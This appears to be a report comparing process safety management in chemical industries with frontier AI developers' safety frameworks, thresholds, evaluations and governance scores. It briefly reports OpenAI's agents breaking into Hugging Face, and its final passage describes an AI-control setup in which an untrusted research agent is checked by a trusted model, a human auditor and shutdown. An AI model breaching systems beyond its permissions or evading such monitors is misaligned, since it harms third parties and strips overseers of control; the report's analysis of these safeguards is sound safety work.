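# Safety management at AI developers compared with process safety management

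## Process safety management and AI developers' safety frameworks

Process safety is the discipline of preventing and limiting rare, severe accidents that happen when an organisation loses control of hazardous material or energy. It developed in chemical plants, refineries, gas terminals and offshore platforms, where one failure can kill hundreds of people. Operators of such sites run a safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities, procedures, checks and records an organisation uses to control its hazards. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models have been publishing safety frameworks with a related purpose. These documents describe how a developer finds, assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with a biological weapon or an automated cyberattack.

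Histories of process safety usually begin with the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. According to the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025), the main causes were that nobody had assessed the effect of a temporary design change made during maintenance and that the site lacked people with the expertise to see the danger. Much of what plants must do today, such as reviewing changes and placing control rooms at a safe distance, stems from accidents like this one. AI developers have had far less time to learn, as the oldest of their frameworks, Anthropic's, dates from September 2023.

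### Process safety and occupational safety

The IChemE Safety Centre, an industry-funded body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines process safety in *Process Safety Competency* (2020) as managing the integrity of operating systems through inherently safer design, sound engineering and disciplined operation. Its definition focuses on loss of control, while an older and more widely cited one, from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), focuses on the release of hazardous materials or energy. A chemical reaction, for example, can run out of control well before anything leaks. The experts who advised the Australian Institute of Health and Safety preferred "control" because they thought this small shift could be the key to prevention.

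Occupational safety protects the people who work with a system from harms such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Process safety focuses on the system itself, usually involves larger amounts of energy, and deals with accidents that are rare but very damaging. A road tanker carrying liquefied petroleum gas needs both. The process safety engineer checks the integrity of the tank, the valves that shut when gas flows too fast, and the couplings that break away cleanly if the driver drives away with the hose attached. The occupational safety adviser checks how the driver climbs into the cab and how much the hose weighs.

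Managers who confuse personal safety with process safety can believe that a dangerous site is safe. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian writer on industrial disasters, pointed out that no airline advertises its rate of lost-time injuries, because that figure mostly reflects baggage handling and stress, and passengers know that it doesn't measure the chance of a crash. Refineries and gas plants long confused the two kinds of safety. At Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where an explosion killed two people in 1998, attention to personal safety had drawn attention away from process safety. Explosions at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 helped to persuade the industry that injury statistics cannot measure the risk of a major accident. An AI developer could make a similar error if it took a low rate of rude or mistaken chatbot answers as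 evidence that the risk of catastrophic misuse was low.

### The six elements

The Safety Centre divides the work of preventing major accidents into six elements, which it also calls functional areas or pillars. It first set them out in *Process Safety and the ISC* (2014) and briefly defines each in its *Framework*.

Knowledge and competence means that people understand the possible consequences of their actions and can perform their tasks consistently to an agreed standard. This requirement applies to design engineers and senior managers as well as operators. Engineering and design means choosing equipment and safety systems by the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures from removing the hazard at the top to protective clothing at the bottom. This work starts before the plant is built and continues until it is demolished. Systems and procedures are an organisation's established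 ways of working. The Centre defines this element broadly, including both the instructions for a single job on the plant and the way the company allocates its funds.

Assurance is the inspection, testing, monitoring, verification and audit that an organisation uses to learn whether its safeguards exist and work. It also includes the measurements and feedback that turn findings into action. Company boards have a part in it, and the Centre warns them to seek assurance rather than reassurance that everything is fine. Human factors concerns how the job, the individual and the organisation affect what people do at work. It includes fatigue, badly designed control rooms, floods of alarms and poor communication between shifts. Culture is "the way we do things around here", a phrase the Centre takes from a 1966 management book. The Centre expects leadership in all six elements, so it doesn't list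 leadership as a separate one.

The boundaries between the elements are loose. In 2014 the Centre described culture both as an element and as a subset of human factors. Its 2020 guide divides 18 competence topics among the elements and puts management of change under engineering and design. Management of change is the rule that someone must review a modification for new hazards and authorise it beforehand. The 2014 paper gives examples of it under engineering and design and also under systems and procedures. An AI developer's practice may likewise belong to two elements, so its exact classification matters little.

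The Centre also cautions that its framework "is not a management system and does not seek to create a management system". The framework is a way of viewing process safety across an organisation, and the 2014 paper assumes that the reader's organisation already has a management system. The six elements are not requirements that an organisation can comply with or breach. This makes them suitable for a comparison with another industry, because one can ask whether something at an AI company does the job of each element without expecting the company to keep the same documents as a refinery.

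### Why the Centre speaks of a chain

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which he first developed in 1990, is the best-known picture of how accidents happen despite an organisation's defences. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Some holes are old and hidden, such as those left by a poor management decision, while others open suddenly when somebody makes a mistake or equipment fails. The holes shift, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

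The IChemE Safety Centre advises against treating the six elements as six slices in the Swiss cheese model, because several failures within one element can be enough to cause an accident. Suppose the designers of a reactor choose a relief valve that is too small, set the high-pressure alarm too high, and connect the automatic shutdown to a sensor that sticks. These faults all belong to engineering and design. Operators who are well trained, rested and conscientious, and who have excellent procedures, may still get no warning before the vessel bursts.

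The Centre therefore pictures the elements as links in a chain. Unlike a link in an ordinary chain, each has several layers that strengthen it, so one fault is not enough to break it. Reason's slices of cheese still apply within a link. In the example's engineering link, the relief valve, the alarm and the shutdown are slices, and the accident happens only if all of them fail. But the Centre rejects the idea that one element can substitute for another. If the Centre is right, thorough testing of a model does not make up for careless handling of changes to it, and an average across the six elements would hide a serious weakness in one of them.

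### Other ways of dividing the same ground

In the United States, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule gives the term "process safety management" a specific legal meaning. The rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. It has 14 elements: employee participation, process safety information, process hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, contractors, pre-startup safety review, mechanical integrity, hot work permits (for welding and other jobs that make sparks), management of change, incident investigation, emergency planning and response, compliance audits, and trade secrets. Culture is not one of the elements, and human factors are included only as one of the matters a hazard analysis must address.

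The CCPS scheme, published in 2007 as *Risk Based Process Safety*, is voluntary and wider. It has 20 elements in four groups. Five elements concern commitment to process safety, including culture, workforce involvement and outreach to stakeholders. Two concern understanding hazards and risk. Nine cover the daily management of risk, from operating procedures to emergency management. The other four cover learning from experience: incident investigation, metrics, auditing and management review. The IChemE Safety Centre compared this scheme with its own, which has six elements, and matched most of the 20 to several of the six. It matched asset integrity, which means keeping equipment fit for its purpose, to all six.

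The release of dioxin from a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to European law on process safety. The Seveso directive, now in its third version (2012), requires operators to show how they manage their sites safely. For sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, this includes a safety management system and a written safety report. An annex lists seven matters the system must cover: organisation and personnel, identification and evaluation of major hazards, operational control, management of change, emergency planning, performance monitoring, and audit and review.

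The counts of 14, 20 and seven differ more because some schemes divide the material more finely than because they disagree about what a plant should do. All of them include hazard analysis, control of changes, emergency planning and audit. A more important difference is what they require of the operator. OSHA lists what an employer must do, while the Seveso directive leaves more of the method to the operator and requires the operator to demonstrate that it works.

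### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ in length and strictness, but most follow the sequence described in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

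A developer begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI model could lead to severe harm. In the most common ones, the model helps someone make a biological weapon, helps with or carries out cyberattacks, or automates AI research so fully that progress speeds up sharply. Some companies cover other threats too. Google DeepMind, for instance, includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

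The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey have capability thresholds.

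Capability thresholds work much like the threshold quantities in chemical safety law. The OSHA rule and the Seveso directive apply to a site because of how much of a substance it holds, whether or not anyone has estimated the probability of an accident there. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. But capabilities are harder to measure than quantities. An inspector can establish how many tonnes of chlorine are in a tank, whereas an AI developer has to infer a capability from tests, and a poor test can miss it.

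The next step is the tests, which developers call evaluations. A good evaluation tries to draw out everything the model can do, because a criminal who gets hold of the model will try to do the same. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to do this, and nine address when or how often evaluations take place. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several small departures from its own policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these departures had posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval to six months, saying that haste lowers the quality of the tests.

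If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards of two broad kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model without the developer's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model through access controls, automatic filters and monitoring. METR found security measures in eleven of twelve frameworks and deployment measures in all twelve.

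The last step is the decision to proceed or stop. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Nine of the frameworks in METR's survey had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Earlier, when only a handful of companies had published frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every existing one contained a commitment to restrict development and release when safeguards fall short.

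OpenAI followed this sequence with a model called Astra. Under the company's cyber threshold, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached High. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had performed strongly enough in preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out Critical. It then held back a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and that it could be released only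 with stronger safeguards.

### The versions in force in December 2026

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Until February, when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2, the policy required Anthropic to meet a named standard of safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. The policy now relies more on disclosure, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on all its deployed models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. One goal was to develop an internal method of breaking its own chemical and biological weapons filters that performed at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the goal as completed on October 6, 2026.

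Critics have focused more on what Anthropic removed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic could also change the earlier versions, but those contained definite promises that outsiders could use to judge a change. In version 3.1, the company added that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, as any company is. METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting predates these changes and relies on version 2.2.

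The thresholds themselves remain, and one of them may already count as reached. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that this threshold should count as reached, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech that relies on Gizmodo.

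OpenAI's last confirmed edition of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 15. It may soon be replaced, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) connects the rewrite with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, and it covers the reporting of incidents and changes to the framework itself.

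The latest confirmed version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.0, which METR listed in December 2025. It may be out of date, because these documents can change several times a year. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026.

### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as voluntary when it released version 3.0, but some developers are now legally required to write one. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies may sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a framework with measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act by other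 means. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, directly requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites, implement it and comply with it. The statute lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the company decide what those thresholds are. In this respect it is closer to the Seveso directive than to the OSHA rule. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

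## What counts as an analogue, and how many there are

AI developers seldom use the vocabulary of process safety, so this report compares practices by what they do. An AI developer's practice counts as an analogue of a process-safety element if it does the same job, whatever the developer calls it, and meets three further conditions. Something definite must trigger it, such as a date, a test result or a planned release. A named person or body must be responsible for it. There must be evidence from tests or a real case that it works. Without these conditions, almost any sentence about safety in a company document could be read as describing an analogue. At Flixborough, for example, a general instruction to take care with modifications would have done little without a rule that triggered a review and someone qualified to carry it out.

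*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also includes triggers, owners and evidence. It adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and was written mostly by staff of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. One example in the paper is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then sets paired thresholds for a key risk indicator, which measures danger, for instance through a model's performance on certain tasks, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When a model passes the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they can't, development stops until they do. Each risk has a named owner, the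 board oversees senior management's decisions, and an independent audit function can challenge those decisions.

In this scheme, any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold) determine the third. Plant engineers do similar arithmetic. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the safeguards must fail no more than once in every 1,000 times they are needed.

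### Three practices put to the test

Go/no-go protocols are a clear match. The OSHA rule requires a pre-startup safety review before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified unit. The operator must confirm that the equipment matches its design, procedures are in place and staff are trained. A go/no-go protocol at an AI developer sets out who decides whether a model may proceed, and on what basis. The trigger is a planned release or a worrying test result. Ownership is also clear. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. There is also evidence of use, since OpenAI held back work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI and found that these protocols were the strongest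 part of decision-making.

Even a clear match has to be confirmed company by company. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the advisory group. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share those results.

Capability thresholds are a partial match for safe operating limits. A safe operating limit is the highest or lowest temperature, pressure or flow at which a unit may run. Engineers derive it from the design of the equipment, instruments read the value continuously, and the operating procedures explain what happens beyond the limit and how to get back within it. Crossing a capability threshold also triggers action. But *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk standards and found only an implicit connection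 between the thresholds and risk. Developers rarely explain how likely or how severe the harm would be at a given threshold. It is also unclear whether the same tier represents the same level of risk in, say, biology and automated AI research.

The response to exceeding a limit also differs. A plant operator lowers the pressure when it passes its limit, whereas a developer whose model passes a threshold usually keeps the capability and adds safeguards, which is more like building a stronger vessel. Campos and colleagues take an approach closer to the plant operator's. Because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, they treat the model's capability as the main thing a developer can vary to keep risk within its tolerance.

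"Assurance processes" share a name with plant assurance but do a different job. Plant assurance includes testing relief valves and auditing maintenance records. SaferAI's researchers use "assurance processes" for a kind of safeguard, alongside security and deployment measures, that would provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. One example is examining the model's internal workings for signs of deception. Much of this is still research. Because these processes do a different job, the questions of trigger, owner and evidence do not apply to them. The nearest counterparts to plant assurance have other names, such as audits, repeated evaluations and stress tests of filters.

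### The six elements side by side

The table applies the test to the nearest published AI practice for each element, using the framework versions that SaferAI scored. "Present" means at least one developer meets all four conditions. "Partial" means a practice does some of the job but fails at least one condition, and "absent" means no practice in those frameworks appears to do the job. Each verdict covers only the practice named in its row, which may be a small part of the element.

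| Element | Plant practice | Nearest AI practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and competence | Agreed standards of competence for operators, engineers and managers | Compulsory information-security training at Anthropic; safety drills at NVIDIA | Partial |
| Engineering and design | Equipment and safety systems chosen by the hierarchy of controls | Protection of model weights, filters and access controls | Partial |
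| Systems and procedures | Operating procedures and a safety review before start-up | Go/no-go protocols for development and release | Present |
| Assurance | Inspection, testing and audit of safeguards | Repeated evaluations, stress tests and outside reviews | Partial |
| Human factors | Control of fatigue, workload, alarms and shift handovers | None identified | Absent |
| Culture | Shared priorities that leaders support and staff act on | Anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation | Partial |

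By this count, one element has a full analogue, one has none, and four have partial analogues, for different reasons. The training in the first row covers only security, and a person can complete it without being competent to judge a dangerous model. The engineering safeguards exist, but no framework in SaferAI's study proves that they are strong enough for the thresholds that require them. The outside reviews of Anthropic's policy checked whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. Reporting channels have a clear trigger and often a clear owner, but they are a small part of a culture, and a written promise of protection does not show that staff feel able to use them.

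### SaferAI's count of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made a much finer count by turning the scheme of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria. Through that scheme, the criteria derive from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The study covers the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised at Seoul. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards and their monitoring), and risk governance.

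Each company received a score between 0 and 100% on each criterion, where 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% "moderately addressed". Firm commitments scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the other three groups. Two colleagues then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework, which the study discloses.

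The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median, and it varies a good deal between the four groups.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
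| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, 55 percentage points between the median and the ceiling. At least one company has a well-developed answer to most of the governance criteria, which makes the ceiling high, but it is seldom the same company, so the median is low. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic an executive responsible for its policy, and OpenAI a board committee that can review decisions. Most of the other companies describe none of these in any detail. In risk analysis, often no company has a well-developed answer. For instance, no company states its tolerance as a product of probability and severity, so even the imaginary company scores zero on that criterion.

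Stelling and colleagues suggest that the AI industry needs to adopt existing governance practices but develop new methods of risk analysis. Banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, which an AI developer could copy. But methods for calculating the risk from a frontier model may not exist yet.

The first half of this reading is persuasive, although familiarity with good governance is evidently not enough. Microsoft and Amazon are large companies with established corporate governance, but they scored only 25% and 21% in this group. They may not have carried their existing practices into their frameworks, or AI may need different practices.

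The second half depends partly on how demanding the criteria are. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and if nobody meets a criterion, the science could be missing or the criterion could be unrealistic. There are candidate methods for linking test results to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues, for example, propose asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Success at that task would then indicate that increase in risk.

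The answer would still be an estimate that is difficult to check. The American aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers can support such a figure with records of how often components fail, but AI developers have no comparable record of attacks that a model made possible.

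### What the scores leave out

None of the 65 criteria covers human factors or whether a developer's staff are competent for their work. The closest ones cover the expertise of the people who search a model for unknown dangers, whether the executive risk officer has enough staff, and risk training and safety drills, which count as signs of a strong risk culture. The three culture criteria together make up 10% of the governance group, or 2.5% of the overall score, and the one that mentions training and drills makes up less than 1% of the overall score.

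The study's criteria come from how executives, boards and auditors manage risk, and they have little to do with the operator at the control panel. A refinery could do well on most of them even if its night shift was exhausted and its alarms were impossible to follow. "Absent" is the least secure verdict in the table of elements, because the study did not examine human factors and so cannot establish that the frameworks ignore them.

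Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge limits in their method. They scored written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would score lower than a careless one with a long document. They checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality, so a capability threshold earns credit even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model. Choosing between scores such as 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement, and the researchers tried to limit this subjectivity by publishing their reasons for every score.

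The ranking depends on the choice of evidence. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments.

The top score belongs to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force, and the 54% ceiling is partly based on that version. Two other companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, which weakens the trigger under the four-part test. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes the owner harder to identify. Neither company explained its changes, whereas Anthropic published long arguments for its new version.

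Companies have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a specific promise is easier to break than a general one. Vagueness matters less if a framework is mainly a working document for developing a company's methods. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the present frameworks are better suited to that purpose than to holding a company to account.

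### Frameworks and international risk standards

Ziosi and colleagues reached similar conclusions in October 2025 without giving scores. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, a general risk management guide, and ISO 14971, which applies to medical devices. Several SaferAI researchers, including Campos, were co-authors, so the agreement with SaferAI is not fully independent.

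Risk standards describe how to look for hazards without fixing a list of them, whereas safety frameworks usually start with a list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe what to do about each item. Most of the five frameworks are also unclear about whether the people responsible will have enough staff and money, which the standards require. The frameworks rarely explain how the company plans to implement its safeguards.

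"Evaluation" has a different meaning in the standards than it does at AI developers. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The evaluations that AI developers run on their models belong to the earlier step of analysis, so a company can publish many of them without stating how it judged the risk.

The frameworks also have features that the standards lack or rarely include. Some use a quick test for warning signs to decide when a model needs a deeper examination. Some provide for stress tests by outsiders, or for releasing a model in stages to give others time to prepare. Frameworks can change within months, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. A standard usually expects an organisation to define a system's purpose and context before assessing its risks. The designers of a chlorine plant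 can do this, but it is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, which has no single use.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses intended use as its first difficulty. The paper reviews the literature on five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types. In the first, scientists do not agree on an answer. In the second, an emerging AI practice conflicts with established risk management or undermines it. The third type is failures of implementation, where people agree on what to do and the practice fits the established approach, but organisations do not carry it out well.

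Two of these types resemble SaferAI's division between missing methods and practices that companies have failed to adopt. Another type, conflict with established practice, matters for a comparison with process safety because copying a plant's procedure would not solve a problem of that type. Ziosi and colleagues left out governance to keep the work manageable, so their paper cannot settle whether SaferAI is right about it. They also warn against treating a short list of problems in an area as a sign of progress. Researchers may not yet understand the area well enough to describe its problems.

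## Finding hazards and ensuring competence

The IChemE Safety Centre places hazard identification under knowledge and competence, along with understanding process safety concepts and knowing the hazards at one's own site. This makes sense because engineers can only design safeguards against dangers somebody has thought of, as the Flixborough accident showed. A good method makes finding hazards depend less on inspiration, but people still have to be competent to use it.

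### How a HAZOP works

The consultancy Primatech calls the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. A team divides the drawings of a plant into small parts called nodes, such as one pipe or one vessel. For each node, the team states the design intent, which is how that part should operate. It then combines a short list of guide words with physical quantities such as flow and pressure to describe deviations from that intent. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, traces the consequences, and notes any safeguards.

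Suppose the node is a pipe that carries liquid from a pump to a vessel. The design intent is a flow of 150 cubic metres per hour at 15 bar and 80°C, the example figures in Projectmaterials' *What Is HAZOP?* The guide word "more", applied to pressure, could produce this line in the team's worksheet:

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | More pressure | The valve on the vessel's outlet closes while the pump is running | Pressure builds up in the pipe and the vessel, and the vessel may burst | Relief valve, high-pressure alarm, automatic shutdown |

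If the team thinks the safeguards are too weak, it adds a recommendation and names the engineers who must act on it. It then considers "less pressure", "no flow" and "reverse flow" before moving to the next pipe.

A HAZOP is systematic because the team works from a complete drawing and a fixed list of deviations. Projectmaterials lists five guide words (no, more, less, reverse and other than) and five quantities (flow, pressure, temperature, level and composition). That makes 25 combinations for each node, although a few, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless. Since the drawing shows every pipe and vessel, the team knows when it has finished. Outsiders can also check its work. The report format in the *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, has sections for the team members, guide words, main findings and resulting actions. The team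 may still miss some causes, but it has to consider reverse flow even in a pipe where it seems absurd.

A HAZOP needs a nearly finished design. In their lecture slides for *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand say that companies usually carry one out as a final check on the detailed design. By then, changes are expensive. Operators can also use a HAZOP on an existing plant to find modifications that would make it safer.

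### Threat modelling at AI developers

The closest practice to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at AI developers is threat modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats it as a branch of risk modelling, which maps the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In threat modelling, analysts usually assume an adversary who wants to cause the harm, such as a terrorist or a cybercriminal. The causes in a typical HAZOP, such as a tripped pump or a fouled heat exchanger, don't involve intent to harm.

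AI developers publish little about how they identify hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that those that describe their methods mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic procedure. It cites the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and at least three of these companies have since issued newer versions. Developers may also use structured methods internally without publishing them.

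Meta's framework contains one of the fuller published examples of risk modelling. It names catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and lists the abilities a model would need. In one scenario, an AI carries out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network for a purpose such as ransom. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score among the twelve companies. xAI scored 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. No company published estimates of probability or severity for its scenarios.

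Meta starts with a catastrophe and works backwards to how it could happen, whereas a HAZOP team starts with a small deviation and may find an accident that nobody had in mind. Working backwards suits deliberate misuse, because an attacker also starts with a goal and looks for a way to reach it. However, it produces no scenario for a catastrophe missing from the original list. Workshop participants also lack a clear end point, whereas a HAZOP team finishes when it has examined every pipe on the drawing.

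### What could replace the drawing

AI developers have no equivalent of an engineer's drawing for their models. Engineers choose the size and position of each pipe, but training sets a model's billions of internal numbers by fitting them to data. Touzet and colleagues write that developers therefore lack a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. Developers can describe the model's architecture in full, but the abilities that emerge from training do not appear in that description.

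One possible substitute is a map of the model's internal workings. Interpretability researchers are trying to produce one, but Touzet and colleagues judge their results so far to be limited. Another is a list of the abilities found in tests, but it contains only what somebody thought to test, so it has the same gap as the workshop. The list is also a poor guide to harm by itself, because the damage depends on who uses the ability, against what target and by what route.

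A third possibility is to diagram the system around the model. People designed the system's filters, monitors, access permissions and review procedures, and they can describe how these connect. A team could examine each connection without understanding what happens inside the model, and other industries already have a method for this.

### STPA step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how people and machines control a system. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying theory in the early 2000s, partly because older methods that look for failed components miss accidents in which every component works as designed. She and John Thomas published the STPA handbook in 2018. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) introduces the method with the example of a company repairing a roof, which can be extended to all four steps of STPA.

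The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here the loss is a worker's death. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts of the system that the company can control, which include this roof but not the neighbour's. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition is narrower than "a source of potential harm". A worker beside an open edge is in a hazardous state. The analyst inverts this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that nobody may work beside an open edge.

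In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows each controller (a person, a team or a computer program) and the process it controls. Arrows in one direction represent control actions, such as a supervisor's order to leave the roof in high wind. Arrows in the other represent feedback, such as the reading on a wind gauge. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation and can be wrong.

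The third step serves the same purpose as the guide words. For every control action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise if the controller does not take the action, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For instance, the supervisor might never give the order, or might give it after the wind has become dangerous.

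Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. The gauge could be broken, the supervisor could believe the wind was about to drop, or the client could be pressing to get the job finished. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios, and they lead to safety requirements. The company might install a second gauge and let the supervisor stop work without asking the client.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They spoke to people involved with each type of system and, for the insulin project, met two researchers monthly for eight months. They concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI but need adapting, to a degree that depends on how opaque and autonomous the system is. People also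 disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator, whereas everyone agrees that a plane should not crash. The study mainly records the researchers' own experience of using STPA, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that it beats the alternatives.

### An STPA of an AI agent

Mylius applied STPA to a system much closer to the concerns of the safety frameworks. He started from a sketch of a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent internally for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent can work with confidential code and browse the web. A weaker but trusted model and a human auditor check its work, software resets its memory between tasks, and a team of developers can shut it down.

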